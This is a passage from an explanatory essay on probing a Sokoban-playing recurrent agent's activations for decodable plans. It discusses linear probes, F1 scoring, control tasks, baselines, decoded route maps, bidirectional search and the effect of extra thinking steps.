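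The chess research has the same problem. Accuracy for most of McGrath and colleagues' concepts stopped rising halfway through the network, and they concluded that their concepts covered only the earlier layers. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that researchers who study the program through human concepts can discover only knowledge that it shares with humans. Concepts are also unusually easy to guess in chess and Sokoban, because the rules are exact. *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a forum post about McGrath and colleagues' study, raises the concern that the approach will be hard to extend to more realistic domains where nobody can reliably write concepts as code.

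Bush and colleagues reply that an experimenter can at least test a specific guess and reject it. They tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, in which case it should represent concepts such as "action to take in three time steps". They trained linear probes on a layer's entire cell state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes that received the raw board. Bush and colleagues consider the hypothesis falsified. The result rules out only a list that a linear probe can read, since the network could still encode future actions in a more complicated way. But the test did distinguish between two reasonable guesses, because the same kind of probe succeeded on the square-level concepts with far fewer weights.

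Testing guessed concepts one at a time can't cover every possibility, and each new game needs new guesses. For Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, Bush and colleagues suggest using the bricks the agent plans to remove over the next ten hits as the concept. They had to change their concept when they moved from Sokoban to the maze game Mini PacMan.

Unsupervised methods avoid the initial guess by looking for recurring patterns in the activations without labels. McGrath and colleagues tried one that breaks activations down into a small set of non-negative components. They could interpret some components but couldn't explain most of those in the later layers. In their preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in AlphaZero's activations on complex positions and checked that each concept was informative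 by teaching it to another AI agent. Four top grandmasters then studied example positions for the concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions. The study was small, as Schut and colleagues recognise, but it suggests that people can learn something from a concept that nobody had specified in advance.

A sparse autoencoder is another unsupervised method. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector g as a combination of a few patterns, called features, and then to reconstruct g from them:

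z = ReLU(W_enc(g − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĝ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z gives the strength of one feature, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and ĝ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to bring ĝ close to g. *Position* (2025) explains that there can be more features than activations, but only a few features may be non-zero for any one input. This is meant to make each feature correspond to a single concept.

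Researchers have begun to apply sparse autoencoders to agents. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies agents that play the Game of Hidden Rules, where the player's choices include a shape and a bucket. Its autoencoder must also predict the agent's action scores from the features, which encourages the features to keep information relevant to behaviour. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. It trains an autoencoder on activations from 500 task attempts and looks for features associated with later success or failure. The autoencoder has 2,048 features, of which 64 can be active at once. Like a Sokoban label, an attempt's outcome is available only at the end.

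A sparse autoencoder applied to the Sokoban agent's 32 activations at each square might produce a feature that is active wherever the agent will later push a box off the square to the left. The experimenter would have found part of Box Push Direction without proposing it first, but would still have to recognise it. Looking at the boards on which the feature was active might not help, because the squares would have nothing obvious in common until the experimenter compared them with the agent's later moves. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* also relies on human-defined concepts to identify its features, scoring them against categories such as "selected bucket". Guessing the concept after seeing the candidate features is easier than guessing it beforehand, but a feature that matched none of the experimenter's ideas would remain unexplained.

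## How does a linear probe test whether the agent represents them?

Bush and colleagues recorded the trained agent's cell states as it played, then trained linear probes on them to predict Agent Approach Direction and Box Push Direction for every square. They trained other probes to predict the same labels from the raw board. If the probes on the cell state do much better, the agent has turned the board into a form from which a simple classifier can predict its future moves.

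### Recording activations and training the probes

The agent played 3,000 episodes on levels from the unfiltered Boxoban training set, which produced 106,600 transitions for training the probes, and 1,000 episodes on levels from the validation set, which produced 25,700 for testing them. At each transition, Bush and colleagues recorded the cell state of every layer after the third tick. The training data contain about 6.8 million labelled squares (106,600 × 64). Many of these are near copies, because consecutive boards in an episode differ by a single move. But the test levels were new, so a probe could not score well by memorizing particular boards.

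A 1×1 probe receives the 32 activations at one position of the grid and predicts the label of the matching square. It has one weight per activation for each of the five classes, or 32 × 5 = 160 in total. A 3×3 probe also receives the activations at the eight surrounding positions, so it has 9 × 32 × 5 = 1,440 weights. Each layer and each concept has its own probes, but a probe uses the same weights on all 64 squares. It can therefore succeed only if the agent represents a class such as RIGHT in much the same way in a corner as in the middle of the board.

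The training method is logistic regression, which turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(logit_k) / Σ_j exp(logit_j)

It then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives the correct class. This penalty is about 0.1 for a square where p is 0.9, and 2.3 where p is 0.1. Each probe went through the training data ten times.

Bush and colleagues trained every probe five times from different random starting weights. For the 1×1 probes on the cell state, the standard deviation of the F1 score was at most 0.0008 for any class. But all five runs used the same agent, so we can't infer that probes would score the same on a second agent trained from scratch.

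The baseline probes work the same way, except that they receive the seven numbers that encode each square of the raw board instead of the 32 activations.

### Why accuracy would be misleading

Most levels have many squares that the agent will never step onto again and even more from which it will never push a box. Judging from the precision and recall that Bush and colleagues report for each class, about 80% of squares have the label NEVER for Agent Approach Direction and about 90% for Box Push Direction. A probe that always answered NEVER would therefore be right on about 90% of squares for Box Push Direction without having found any planned push.

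Even a good probe's accuracy would look unimpressive compared with that. If the four directions are about equally common, the best 1×1 probe for Box Push Direction is right on about 99% of squares and the 1×1 baseline on about 91%. However, the baseline misses most of the pushes.

The F1 score avoids this problem by treating each class separately. Precision is the share of the probe's LEFT answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true LEFT squares that it finds. F1 combines them:

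F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Box Push Direction at layer 2, the 1×1 probe has a precision of 0.919 and a recall of 0.930 on LEFT, so its F1 on that class is 0.925. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five classes, with rare and common classes weighted equally. A probe that always predicts NEVER would have an F1 of about 0.95 on that class and 0 on the other four, so its macro F1 would be only 0.19.

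Bush and colleagues plot the macro F1 scores and list the scores for each class in tables. The macro F1 scores below are averages of the class scores in those tables. For example, Box Push Direction at layer 2 gives (0.9943 + 0.9126 + 0.9257 + 0.9247 + 0.9162) / 5 = 0.93, and its baseline gives (0.9634 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.3079) / 5 = 0.25.

| Concept and probe size | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
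|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push Direction, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box Push Direction, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Agent Approach Direction, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent Approach Direction, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The probes predict pushes better than they predict the agent's own steps. One likely reason is that the agent often crosses the same square several times in different directions, and the label records only the next crossing. For the probe to predict that label correctly, the network has to represent which part of the route comes first.

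These scores average over every transition, including those near the end of an episode, when little is left to predict. They also combine pushes one move away with pushes thirty moves away. A score of 0.93 could therefore mean that the agent represents near pushes almost perfectly and distant ones less well.

### Where the information is stored

Comparing probes of different sizes shows how widely the agent spreads information about a square. If it stored everything about a square at the matching position, a 1×1 probe would do nearly as well as a larger one. If it always stored the information one position to the right, a 1×1 probe would fail and a 3×3 probe would succeed. If it spread the information over a wide area, scores would keep rising with 5×5 and 7×7 probes.

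Bush and colleagues tried all four sizes. Larger probes scored slightly higher on the cell state and much higher on the raw board. For Box Push Direction at layer 2, going from 1×1 to 3×3 raises the cell-state score by 0.01 and the raw-board baseline by 0.27. The baseline improves because a single square of the raw board contains little information about what will happen there, and a view of nearby walls, boxes and targets helps. The agent's cell state at each square already contains most of the relevant information, and Bush and colleagues used 1×1 probes for the rest of their experiments.

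The class tables show that this is less true of some layers than others. At layers 1 and 3, the 3×3 probe for Box Push Direction closes about half the gap between the 1×1 probe's score and a perfect score. The gain is larger for some directions than others. At layer 3, for instance, the F1 for LEFT rises from 0.81 to 0.92. Some of the information about these directions may be at neighbouring positions. Alternatively, the 3×3 probe may use the neighbouring positions to correct mistakes, since a planned push on one square makes a push in the same direction on the next square more likely.

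Probe scores are high and similar across all three layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that each layer refines a plan that all of them share. If the network instead built its plan in stages, the representation might be poor in layer 1 and good only in layer 3. The scores fit the idea of a shared plan, but they would also fit three layers that hold copies of the same information.

### Testing alternative concepts

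A probe can score high on one concept because the agent represents a similar one. For example, the agent might represent which squares it will visit but not the directions. Bush and colleagues therefore tested simpler versions of both concepts with two classes, NEVER and AGAIN. Probes did only slightly better on these than on the versions with directions.

That gain is small, which is good evidence that the agent represents directions, especially as the change in scoring favours the simpler concepts. NEVER is the easiest class, and it counts for half of a two-class macro F1 but only a fifth of a five-class one. Bush and colleagues think the remaining difference may come from cases where the agent represents that it will visit a square but hasn't selected what it will do there.

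With 1×1 probes, both concepts scored higher than their reversed versions, moderately for Agent Approach Direction and slightly for Box Push Direction. Large differences were unlikely because the original and reversed labels match along any straight stretch of a route. If a box moves right across four squares, it moves right both onto and off each of the middle two. The labels differ only at corners and at the ends of a route, so probes for the reversed concepts would score decently even if the network stored only the original ones.

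The probes for a list of upcoming actions were barely more accurate than probes trained on the raw board, but each had 10,240 weights (8 × 8 × 32 activations × 5 possible actions), 64 times as many as a 1×1 probe. Bush and colleagues measured accuracy this time because the five actions differ less in frequency than the classes in the earlier probes.

They explain the slight advantage as a by-product of the square-level plan. Suppose the agent is on square c1 and the map has LEFT on b1, the square to its left. Together, these facts imply that the next move may be to the left. But a linear probe adds up contributions from each square separately. It can count the squares labelled LEFT and detect that the agent is on c1, but it can't give the label on b1 more weight when the agent is next to it. The probe can therefore use some of the information in the map, but it can't follow the route.

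Because the probe is linear, a low score rules out only a list encoded in linear form. For example, an agent might go left when two activations, each 0 or 1, are equal and right when they differ. The two activations determine the action, but no weighted sum of them separates the two cases. The agent's policy head applies a non-linear step between the top layer's output and the action scores, so even the next action may not be linearly readable from the cell state.

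A non-linear probe could find such a list, but it might also compute the sequence of actions itself, by locating the agent on the map and following the labels from square to square. In that case, its success would not be evidence that the agent had a list.

### Did the probe do the work?

This problem came up in language research before it arose for game-playing agents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a network that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Probes could predict a word's part of speech from its vector very accurately. But a probe with enough weights and training examples might use the vector only to recognise the word, and learn from the examples which words are usually nouns.

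To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred. The label has nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can do well only by memorising the assignment. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The non-linear probe's accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe is so good at memorising.

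*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on the internals of neural networks, still presents control tasks as a response to this problem, and takes high selectivity to mean that a network encodes the property in question. However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task can be trivial and unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in a control task, so the best possible probe simply memorises each word's label. The paper proposes comparing the activations with a deliberately altered version of them instead. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, notes that later work found the two approaches almost equivalent.

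*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether performance on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The network's representation can help a probe learn even random labels. If a vector makes the word very easy to recognise, a probe will find it easier to learn any label that depends on the word.

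On a Sokoban board, the closest equivalent of recognising a word may be recognising a location. Squares near the edge probably have the label NEVER more often than squares in the middle, so a probe could gain some accuracy just by detecting where a square is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from one point in a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed, and states from early points succeed more often. One control gives every state from the same point the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting where the state came from. Another shuffles the true labels among states from the same point, which preserves the success rate at each point but destroys any other pattern.

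All 50 of the main probes scored higher on the true labels than on labels shuffled in this way. The average difference was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. An experimenter could run the same test in Sokoban by shuffling each square's labels across boards. If the probe's macro F1 then fell close to that of a probe that always predicts NEVER, location would not explain its success on the true labels.

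Memorisation is a smaller worry for the Sokoban probes than for most language probes. A 1×1 probe has only 160 weights to fit millions of labelled squares, and it can't combine its inputs non-linearly. Its input comes from a single position, so it can't trace a route. If the right answer depends on a wall five squares away, the probe can predict it reliably only if the network has already brought that information to the square.

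### Is the raw board a strong enough baseline?

The 1×1 baseline is very weak, because it can learn only one fixed prediction for each of the seven states a square can be in. In the class tables, it never predicts UP, DOWN or LEFT, and its RIGHT predictions are correct 27.07% of the time for both concepts. It has probably learned to predict RIGHT on every square with a box that is not yet on a target, and NEVER everywhere else. The two concepts always have the same class on a square that holds a box, which would explain why the precision is identical.

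The gap between 0.93 and 0.25 therefore exaggerates how much the agent has added. A fairer comparison for the 1×1 probe at layer 2 is the 3×3 baseline, whose input includes the neighbouring walls, boxes and targets. It scores 0.52, which is still much lower. But this baseline is also linear, so it can't express a simple rule such as "the box will go down if there is a wall to its left and a target below". It can add some weight for the wall and some for the target, but it can't add extra weight when both are present. These comparisons show that the labels are much easier to read from the agent's activations than from the board. They don't show whether training was responsible or how complicated a computation the labels require.

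Probing an untrained network would help show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the agent's training. Even with random weights, a DRC(3,3) combines information from different squares non-linearly, and after three ticks every position can depend on the entire board. A probe might be able to use some of these combinations. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe predicted part of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network's representations and 96.6% from ELMo's second trained layer. Judged by accuracy alone, training seemed to have added almost nothing, but selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained one. Researchers studying chess in AlphaZero also probed an untrained network for this reason.

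Bush and colleagues provide some of this missing evidence. They saved a copy of the Sokoban agent every million transitions for the first 50 million and trained new 1×1 probes on each copy. The probes' scores rose mainly early in training and were still somewhat below the finished agent's at 50 million transitions. So the architecture alone doesn't account for the final scores.

However, the labels also changed during training, because they record what each version of the agent went on to do. An agent that has barely begun to learn may move erratically, which would make its path hard to predict from any activations. Part of the rise could therefore come from the agent's behaviour becoming more regular. A cleaner test would run an untrained copy of the network on the finished agent's boards and train probes on the copy's activations to predict the finished agent's labels.

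A non-linear baseline would test how complicated a computation is needed to predict the labels, but the result would depend on the baseline's size. Belinkov describes studies that estimate the best achievable score by training a separate model to predict a property directly from the input. For Sokoban, a very large model of this kind might learn to imitate the agent and predict nearly every label. That wouldn't be evidence against the agent representing the concepts, because the model would have had to perform much of the agent's computation itself.

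A small non-linear network that saw only a 3×3 or 5×5 patch of the raw board would be a more informative baseline, because it could learn the local reactions a rule-based agent might use. If it reached about 0.9, most labels would be predictable from local patterns, and high probe scores would be poor evidence that the agent looks far ahead. If it stayed close to the linear baseline's 0.52, the probes would have to be reading the result of a longer computation.

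Belinkov also describes a measure that accounts for the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy. It is the length of the shortest message that could convey all the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer if the labels are hard to extract, even when a powerful probe would eventually get them right. This would allow a fairer comparison between, say, a non-linear probe on the raw board and a linear probe on the cell state.

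### Information the agent may not use

Researchers train a probe after the network and separately from it, so the network might not use the information that the probe finds. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of probing. In an experiment he ran with two colleagues, every training example had the same value for a linguistic property, which made the property useless for the network's task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the network's activations. Networks can carry information through their layers because nothing in training removes it.

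In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tried to connect probes with behaviour in an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, each trying to connect their own two sides with an unbroken chain. Players learn patterns such as the bridge, in which two pieces have two possible links, so if the opponent blocks one, the player can take the other.

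For each of nine patterns, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without, and trained a linear probe on every layer to tell them apart. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board according to a fixed random rule. The scrambled boards contained the same information, but the patterns no longer meant anything in Hex. The control was useful for patterns called ladders, which lie along the edge of the board and so have few possible arrangements. Probes detected ladders easily, but their selectivity was low, meaning that they did not do much better on the real boards than on the scrambled ones.

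Lovering and colleagues also built 100 test positions for each pattern. In most of these positions, the agent could win only by making the moves the pattern called for. By the end of training, it could use all the helpful patterns to win. It was less reliable with dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. It wasted a move on a dead cell in 25% of these tests, and probes for dead-cell patterns also had lower scores.

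AlphaZero started to improve on the test positions before the probes did. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to AlphaZero's search program, which found the right moves before the neural network learned to represent the patterns behind them. A probe on the network alone would have underestimated what the whole agent could do. The DRC agent has no separate search program, so its skill can't come from outside the network in this way.

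However, these experiments compare averages over many boards. Lovering and colleagues point out that they did not show that failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board leads the agent to misplay it. The agent might get better at both recognising patterns and playing them during training without one ability depending on the other.

In Sokoban, the labels are the agent's own future moves, so the probes are closely tied to behaviour by definition, but the agent may not use a forecast of those moves to choose them. A forecast of where each box will go would also help the value head estimate the return, so training could favour an accurate forecast even if the policy head chose moves from other activations. After training, the value estimate doesn't affect the agent's moves, so if only the value head used the forecast, changing it would alter the estimate but not the moves.

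## How can a plan be watched as it forms?

A probe predicts what will happen on one square. Applying it to all 64 squares produces a map, which Bush and colleagues treat as the agent's plan. They make a new map after every tick, three per move, and look at how routes appear, grow and change from one map to the next. These changes might show whether the network evaluates its plans, which high probe scores alone can't show.

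### From single squares to a decoded plan

To decode a plan, Bush and colleagues apply the 1×1 probes for Box Push Direction and Agent Approach Direction to every position of one layer's cell state. They draw an arrow on each square where a probe predicts a direction and leave squares labelled NEVER blank. The arrows tend to form connected paths, and those for boxes tend to lead from a particular box to a particular target. Together, the arrows often show a complete solution very early in the episode.

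The probe doesn't force its arrows to connect. It predicts each square's class from the 32 activations at that position, without seeing its predictions for neighbouring squares. Accurate predictions would form connected paths anyway, because the agent's real paths are connected. Connected routes that the agent never takes are more informative. If the probe decodes an unbroken line from a box to a target and the box later goes somewhere else, accurate prediction can't explain why the line is connected. The network probably represented that route and then dropped it.

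Decoded plans often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route. Maps of box movements contain far fewer mistakes than maps of the agent's own steps, where most mistakes concern how the agent walks between pushes. Bush and colleagues infer that the network mainly plans routes for the boxes and then adds the agent's steps where it needs them. Later maps almost always correct the mistakes, and some mistakes appear in only one layer.

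Bush and colleagues trained the probes on cell states recorded after the third tick of each move, but they also use them on the first and second ticks. The network might store the same class slightly differently then. A missing arrow at an early tick could therefore mean that the network hasn't planned the push yet, or that it has but the probe can't read the plan.

### A short route replaced by a longer one

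In one of Bush and colleagues' levels, a corridor leads from a box at the upper left down to a target near the centre. At the first tick, the map decoded from layer 2 shows the box going down the corridor and then right, the shortest way to the target. Over the following ticks, within the agent's first two moves, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces this one.

The short route fails because once the box is down in the corridor, the player can push it right only from the square on its left, and the box blocks the way to that square. The box also keeps the player from reaching another box and target at the lower left.

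The level below is a simplified version with two boxes, in the same notation as the earlier levels.

```
##########
#P.......#
#..1.....#
###.###..#
#B2.A....#
##########
```

The next two maps show what Box Push Direction would look like before and after the change, with v for DOWN, > for RIGHT and < for LEFT. They are drawn by hand for this simplified level.

```
##########      ##########
#........#      #........#
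#..v.....#      #..>>>>v.#
###v###..#      ###.###v.#
#B<>A....#      #B<.A<<<.#
##########      ##########
```

The plan on the left needs three pushes to get box 1 to target A, and the one on the right needs nine. The left-hand plan fails at the third push because box 1 is then in the bottom row and the player can't reach the square to its left.

This fault arises only after two more pushes, and depends on where the box will be and where the player will then be able to walk. In the current position, box 1 is free and the corridor is open. A network that found the fault by working through the route would be predicting the route's consequences, as the definition of planning requires. But a network could also detect the fault from the walls alone, because the player can't push a box round a corner if the only way to the square behind the box leads through that corner. A network that had learned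 not to route boxes round such corners would change its map in the same way.

### How routes grow

Bush and colleagues give five examples of each of several patterns, all from levels they designed to make the plans easy to see.

Some routes grow forward from a box. In one episode, the arrows start at the bottom-right box and extend a little further at each step until they meet another piece of route that ends at the top-right target. Other routes grow backward from a target. In another episode, a line of arrows starts at the lower-right target and reaches the lower-right box between the first and fifth ticks. Several routes can also grow during the same tick, for example backward from two targets at the top of the board.

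The maps also change when two boxes have routes to the same target. In one level, the arrows for the first three ticks lead both the upper-left and lower-left boxes to the leftmost target. The upper-left box can't reach any other target. Over the fourth and fifth ticks, the lower-left box's route switches to a target at the top of the board. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has learned that a target can hold only one box.

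A simple rule under which the stronger of two routes suppresses the weaker could also resolve such conflicts. But in this example the network left the target to the box with no alternative, which that rule would not reliably do. Bush and colleagues show a second episode with the same outcome. If the network did this in a large sample of conflicts, simple suppression would become an unlikely explanation.

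### Why search from both ends?

Extending a plan from the start and from the goal until the two parts meet is called bidirectional search. Suppose every position offers b possible moves and the shortest solution has d moves. A search that only goes forward may have to examine about b^d sequences. Two searches that meet halfway examine about

2 × b^(d/2)

With b = 3 and d = 10, that is 486 sequences instead of 59,049.

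Sokoban suits this method because the board shows where every box starts and where the boxes must end up. In a game where the aim is to survive as long as possible, there is no final position to work back from. Bush and colleagues think this is why few reinforcement learning agents search in both directions. They also mention that one of the strongest Sokoban agents that don't use deep learning uses a form of forward-backward planning.

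The calculation above applies to a search through complete arrangements of the board. The decoded routes run across single squares, and there are only 64 of those, so growing a route from both ends saves much less. It still saves time, because a twelve-square route takes twelve ticks if it grows by one square per tick from one end, and six if it grows from both. This matters because the agent has only three ticks before its first move, and a wrong first push can make a level unsolvable.

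Conventional search programs usually extend one position at a time, but a convolution applies the same operation to every square at once, so the network can extend all its routes together without extra computation. In the slides for a conference talk, Bush and colleagues say that the agent's procedure has similarities to bidirectional search. This wording is suitably cautious, because a standard bidirectional search records every position it has reached from each side, and the decoded maps don't show whether the network keeps a similar record.

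### Does the plan improve with time?

Individual examples can't show whether plans usually get better, so Bush and colleagues ran a test over 1,000 episodes. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each episode, which gave it 15 ticks of computation on an unchanging board. They decoded a plan after each tick and compared it with what the agent and the boxes later did. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts in all three layers.

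*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports the same trend for the separately trained DRC(3,3). The researchers also measured the plan's size by adding up the lengths of the chains of arrows that start at boxes and by counting the squares with an arrow. Both measures grew during thinking steps.

They then looked at the moments when this network walks in a loop. They matched each step in a loop with a step at the same point of another episode in which the agent wasn't looping:

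| | In a loop | Not in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the box probe at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Change in F1 per step | +0.96 points | +0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

So the network tends to loop when its decoded plan poorly matches what it will later do, and the plan then improves faster than usual. The faster improvement may be partly because a poor plan has more room to improve.

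F1 in these experiments measures agreement with the agent's later behaviour, so an agent that followed a bad plan to the end would still get a high score. A rising score shows that the network gradually settles on what it will do. This rules out an agent that picks each move from the current board and represents nothing beyond it, but not a slow heuristic, because the result of any computation that takes several ticks is probably easier to predict near the end.

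### Longer corridors need more thinking

If the network builds its routes piece by piece, it should need more ticks for longer routes. Bush and colleagues tested this on another set of levels with the corridor trap described earlier. The player starts right beside the first box, which can block the entrance.

The researchers made versions of each level with corridors of four lengths and counted how many levels the agent solved after zero to five thinking steps. The table shows how many steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels with each corridor length. The last column adds the three ticks that the network always runs before it moves.

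| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 (or 4) | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

The paper gives this experiment's second length as 6 in the set-up but as 4 in the results. It also reports 80 levels of each length, made by reflecting and rotating eight base levels, which can produce at most 64. Neither discrepancy affects the trend. If 6 is the right length, each additional four squares required one more thinking step.

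The decoded plans suggest a reason. In five levels with corridors of length 14, the map after the third tick shows the agent stepping straight into the first box. Without thinking steps, the agent does this and fails. With thinking steps, a path for the agent grows backward from the box at the far end of the corridor. When the path reaches the target at the entrance, the map changes, and the agent now pushes the first box out of the way. It solves all five levels after five thinking steps.

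A heuristic that has to wait for information to spread, like the one described earlier, could show the same dependence on length. However, convolutions can carry a signal three squares per tick, so a signal could cover 14 squares in five ticks, but the agent needed about twelve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* adds that the pool-and-inject mechanism can spread information even faster. The paper also reports that a ResNet, which takes in a much larger area of the board in a single pass, plays worse than the DRC agent. It treats this as weak evidence against heuristics that only wait for information to arrive.

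The timing fits a path that grows by slightly more than one square per tick. But a heuristic could also be slow for reasons other than signal speed. Interventions can test whether the growing path causes the change at the entrance by putting the end of the path in place directly.

### Levels unlike those in training

Bush and colleagues also decoded the agent's plans in kinds of levels it had never seen. If the agent had learned a general procedure for connecting boxes to targets, it should still use that procedure in these levels.

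They first removed the player from the board. Nothing can move in such a level, so the correct label for every square is NEVER, but the probes still decoded routes from boxes to targets. These routes can't be a by-product of accurately forecasting the agent's behaviour, because there was no behaviour to forecast. If the network evaluates routes, it did not reject these ones for lack of a player who could reach the boxes, at least in these levels.

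In some of these levels, the network formed routes, kept them for a while and then, after many steps, represented no plan at all. Bush and colleagues have no explanation for this. The network may drop a plan after a long time without progress, but the examples don't test this possibility.

The agent also formed plans on boards with five or six boxes and as many targets, although it had trained only on boards with four. This helps explain why DRC agents can solve such levels. This result, like Guez and colleagues' seven-box test, is only weak evidence of planning.

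Changing the walls during an episode is a more demanding test, since walls never move in training. In five levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall after the first step to block a route the agent had already planned. In all five, the decoded plan changed to a route around the new wall. In one level, the box's planned route had been straight down, and it became right, down, left and then up.

Removing a wall had less consistent results. In five other levels, this opened a shorter route for one box. The plan switched to the shorter route in three levels and kept the longer one in two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may mark some routes as complete and stop searching for alternatives.

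These two failures bear on how the network evaluates plans. A planner that kept comparing routes by expected return would switch to the shorter one, because every step costs reward and delays the bonus for finishing. A network that repairs broken routes but leaves working ones alone would keep the longer route. It could still meet the definition of planning if it noticed broken routes by predicting where they lead, but it would be checking only whether a plan works, not whether it is the best one available.

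### When the plans appear in training

If the agent benefits from thinking steps because it uses them to plan, the benefit should appear at about the same time in training as the plans. Bush and colleagues tested this on copies of the agent saved every million transitions for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and compared their macro F1 with how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the copy could solve when given five thinking steps. The two were strongly correlated. Copies with low probe scores gained little from thinking steps, and the benefit became reliable only once the scores were fairly high.

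They also measured how much each copy's decoded plan improved between the first and fifteenth ticks. Copies whose plans improved more during thinking steps also solved more additional levels. This correlation matches the hypothesis more closely than the one with overall probe scores, because both quantities measure what the network does with the extra time.

But general skill could explain both correlations. Early in training, an agent gets better at nearly everything. Its behaviour becomes more regular and so easier to predict, and its recurrent computation becomes more useful, so extra ticks help more. Almost any two measures of competence would rise together during this period. The 50 copies also come from a single training run, each a slightly changed version of the one before, so they provide much less evidence than 50 separately trained agents would.

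Later stages of training can help separate these explanations. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* tracked a network over about two billion steps of training. Most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared in the first 70 million. After about 200 million, the benefit levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. But the network kept getting better at medium levels without extra thinking steps, solving 47.9% of them after 100 million steps of training and 76.6% after two billion. So the benefit of thinking doesn't simply follow general skill throughout training.

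The researchers speculate that the network learned better heuristics for deciding when to stop and think on medium levels. The decline may also have a simpler cause, since the share of medium levels that the network failed without extra time fell from 52.1% to 23.4%, leaving fewer for thinking steps to help with.

The paper doesn't track probe scores over this longer period, but doing so would be a good test. If the scores kept rising while the benefit declined, the correlation in Bush and colleagues' data might be specific to early training. Comparing many agents with the same solve rate but different probe scores would be an even better test, because their general skill would be roughly equal.

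### Does a revised plan show evaluation?

Bush and colleagues' main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is that decoded plans change when they would fail. In their examples, the maps show one set of arrows replacing another. The researchers often write in the captions that the agent "realizes" that a route is infeasible, but the change could happen in several ways.

One explanation is that the early route is only a rough guess. At the first tick, information about distant walls may not have reached the squares near a box, so the network might start with arrows that point towards the nearest target and overwrite them as more information arrives. The short route would then appear and disappear without the network having evaluated and rejected it. The network's response to walls added during an episode is harder to explain this way, because the agent had already formed a plan when they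 appeared. But the network receives the board again at every tick, and a local rule that removes arrows leading into a wall would be enough to start repairing the plan.

The examples may also be atypical. Bush and colleagues present 45, five for each of nine kinds of behaviour, all in levels they designed themselves. The examples come from different layers, and some have a map for every tick while others have a map for every move. Nobody has reported how often the network replaces a failing route with a working one in ordinary levels, or how often it drops a working route for no apparent reason. If it changed its plans often and largely at random, a researcher could still find five good examples of almost any pattern. The rising F1 scores make purely random changes unlikely, but they don't show what prompts the changes. Bush and colleagues call this part of their evidence qualitative and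 rely on interventions for firmer conclusions.

Evaluation in the stronger sense would mean comparing alternatives, which a decoded plan is poorly suited to show. The probe gives each square only one class, so only one arrow can lead away from a box. If the network were considering two routes for the same box, the map could show at most one as a connected route from the box. The logits for the other directions might reveal the other route, but the maps leave them out.

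The researchers who studied the other DRC(3,3) used probes and a visual check, and found no values attached to individual plans. Probes given a layer's activations from the entire board predicted the network's overall value estimate almost perfectly, accounting for 97.7% to 99.7% of its variation. Probes given the activations at a single square accounted for 41.0% to 79.2%. The researchers checked by eye whether the single-square predictions corresponded to the values of different plans and found no such pattern. A visual check could easily miss a subtle code, and the later study of the same network's weights found mechanisms, which the probes had not revealed, for cutting off failing routes.

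A larger experiment with decoded plans could settle part of the question. It would use thousands of pairs of levels that differ by a single wall, placed far from the box, so that the short route works in only one level of each pair. If the short route first appeared in the plans equally often in both levels, then disappeared mainly where it would fail, the revisions would have to depend on whether the route works. The experimenter could then vary the number of pushes before the route fails. A network that follows each route to its consequences should take longer to drop a route that fails later, whereas one that recognises bad wall patterns should drop routes equally fast wherever the pattern occurs.

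## Does changing the plan change what the agent does?

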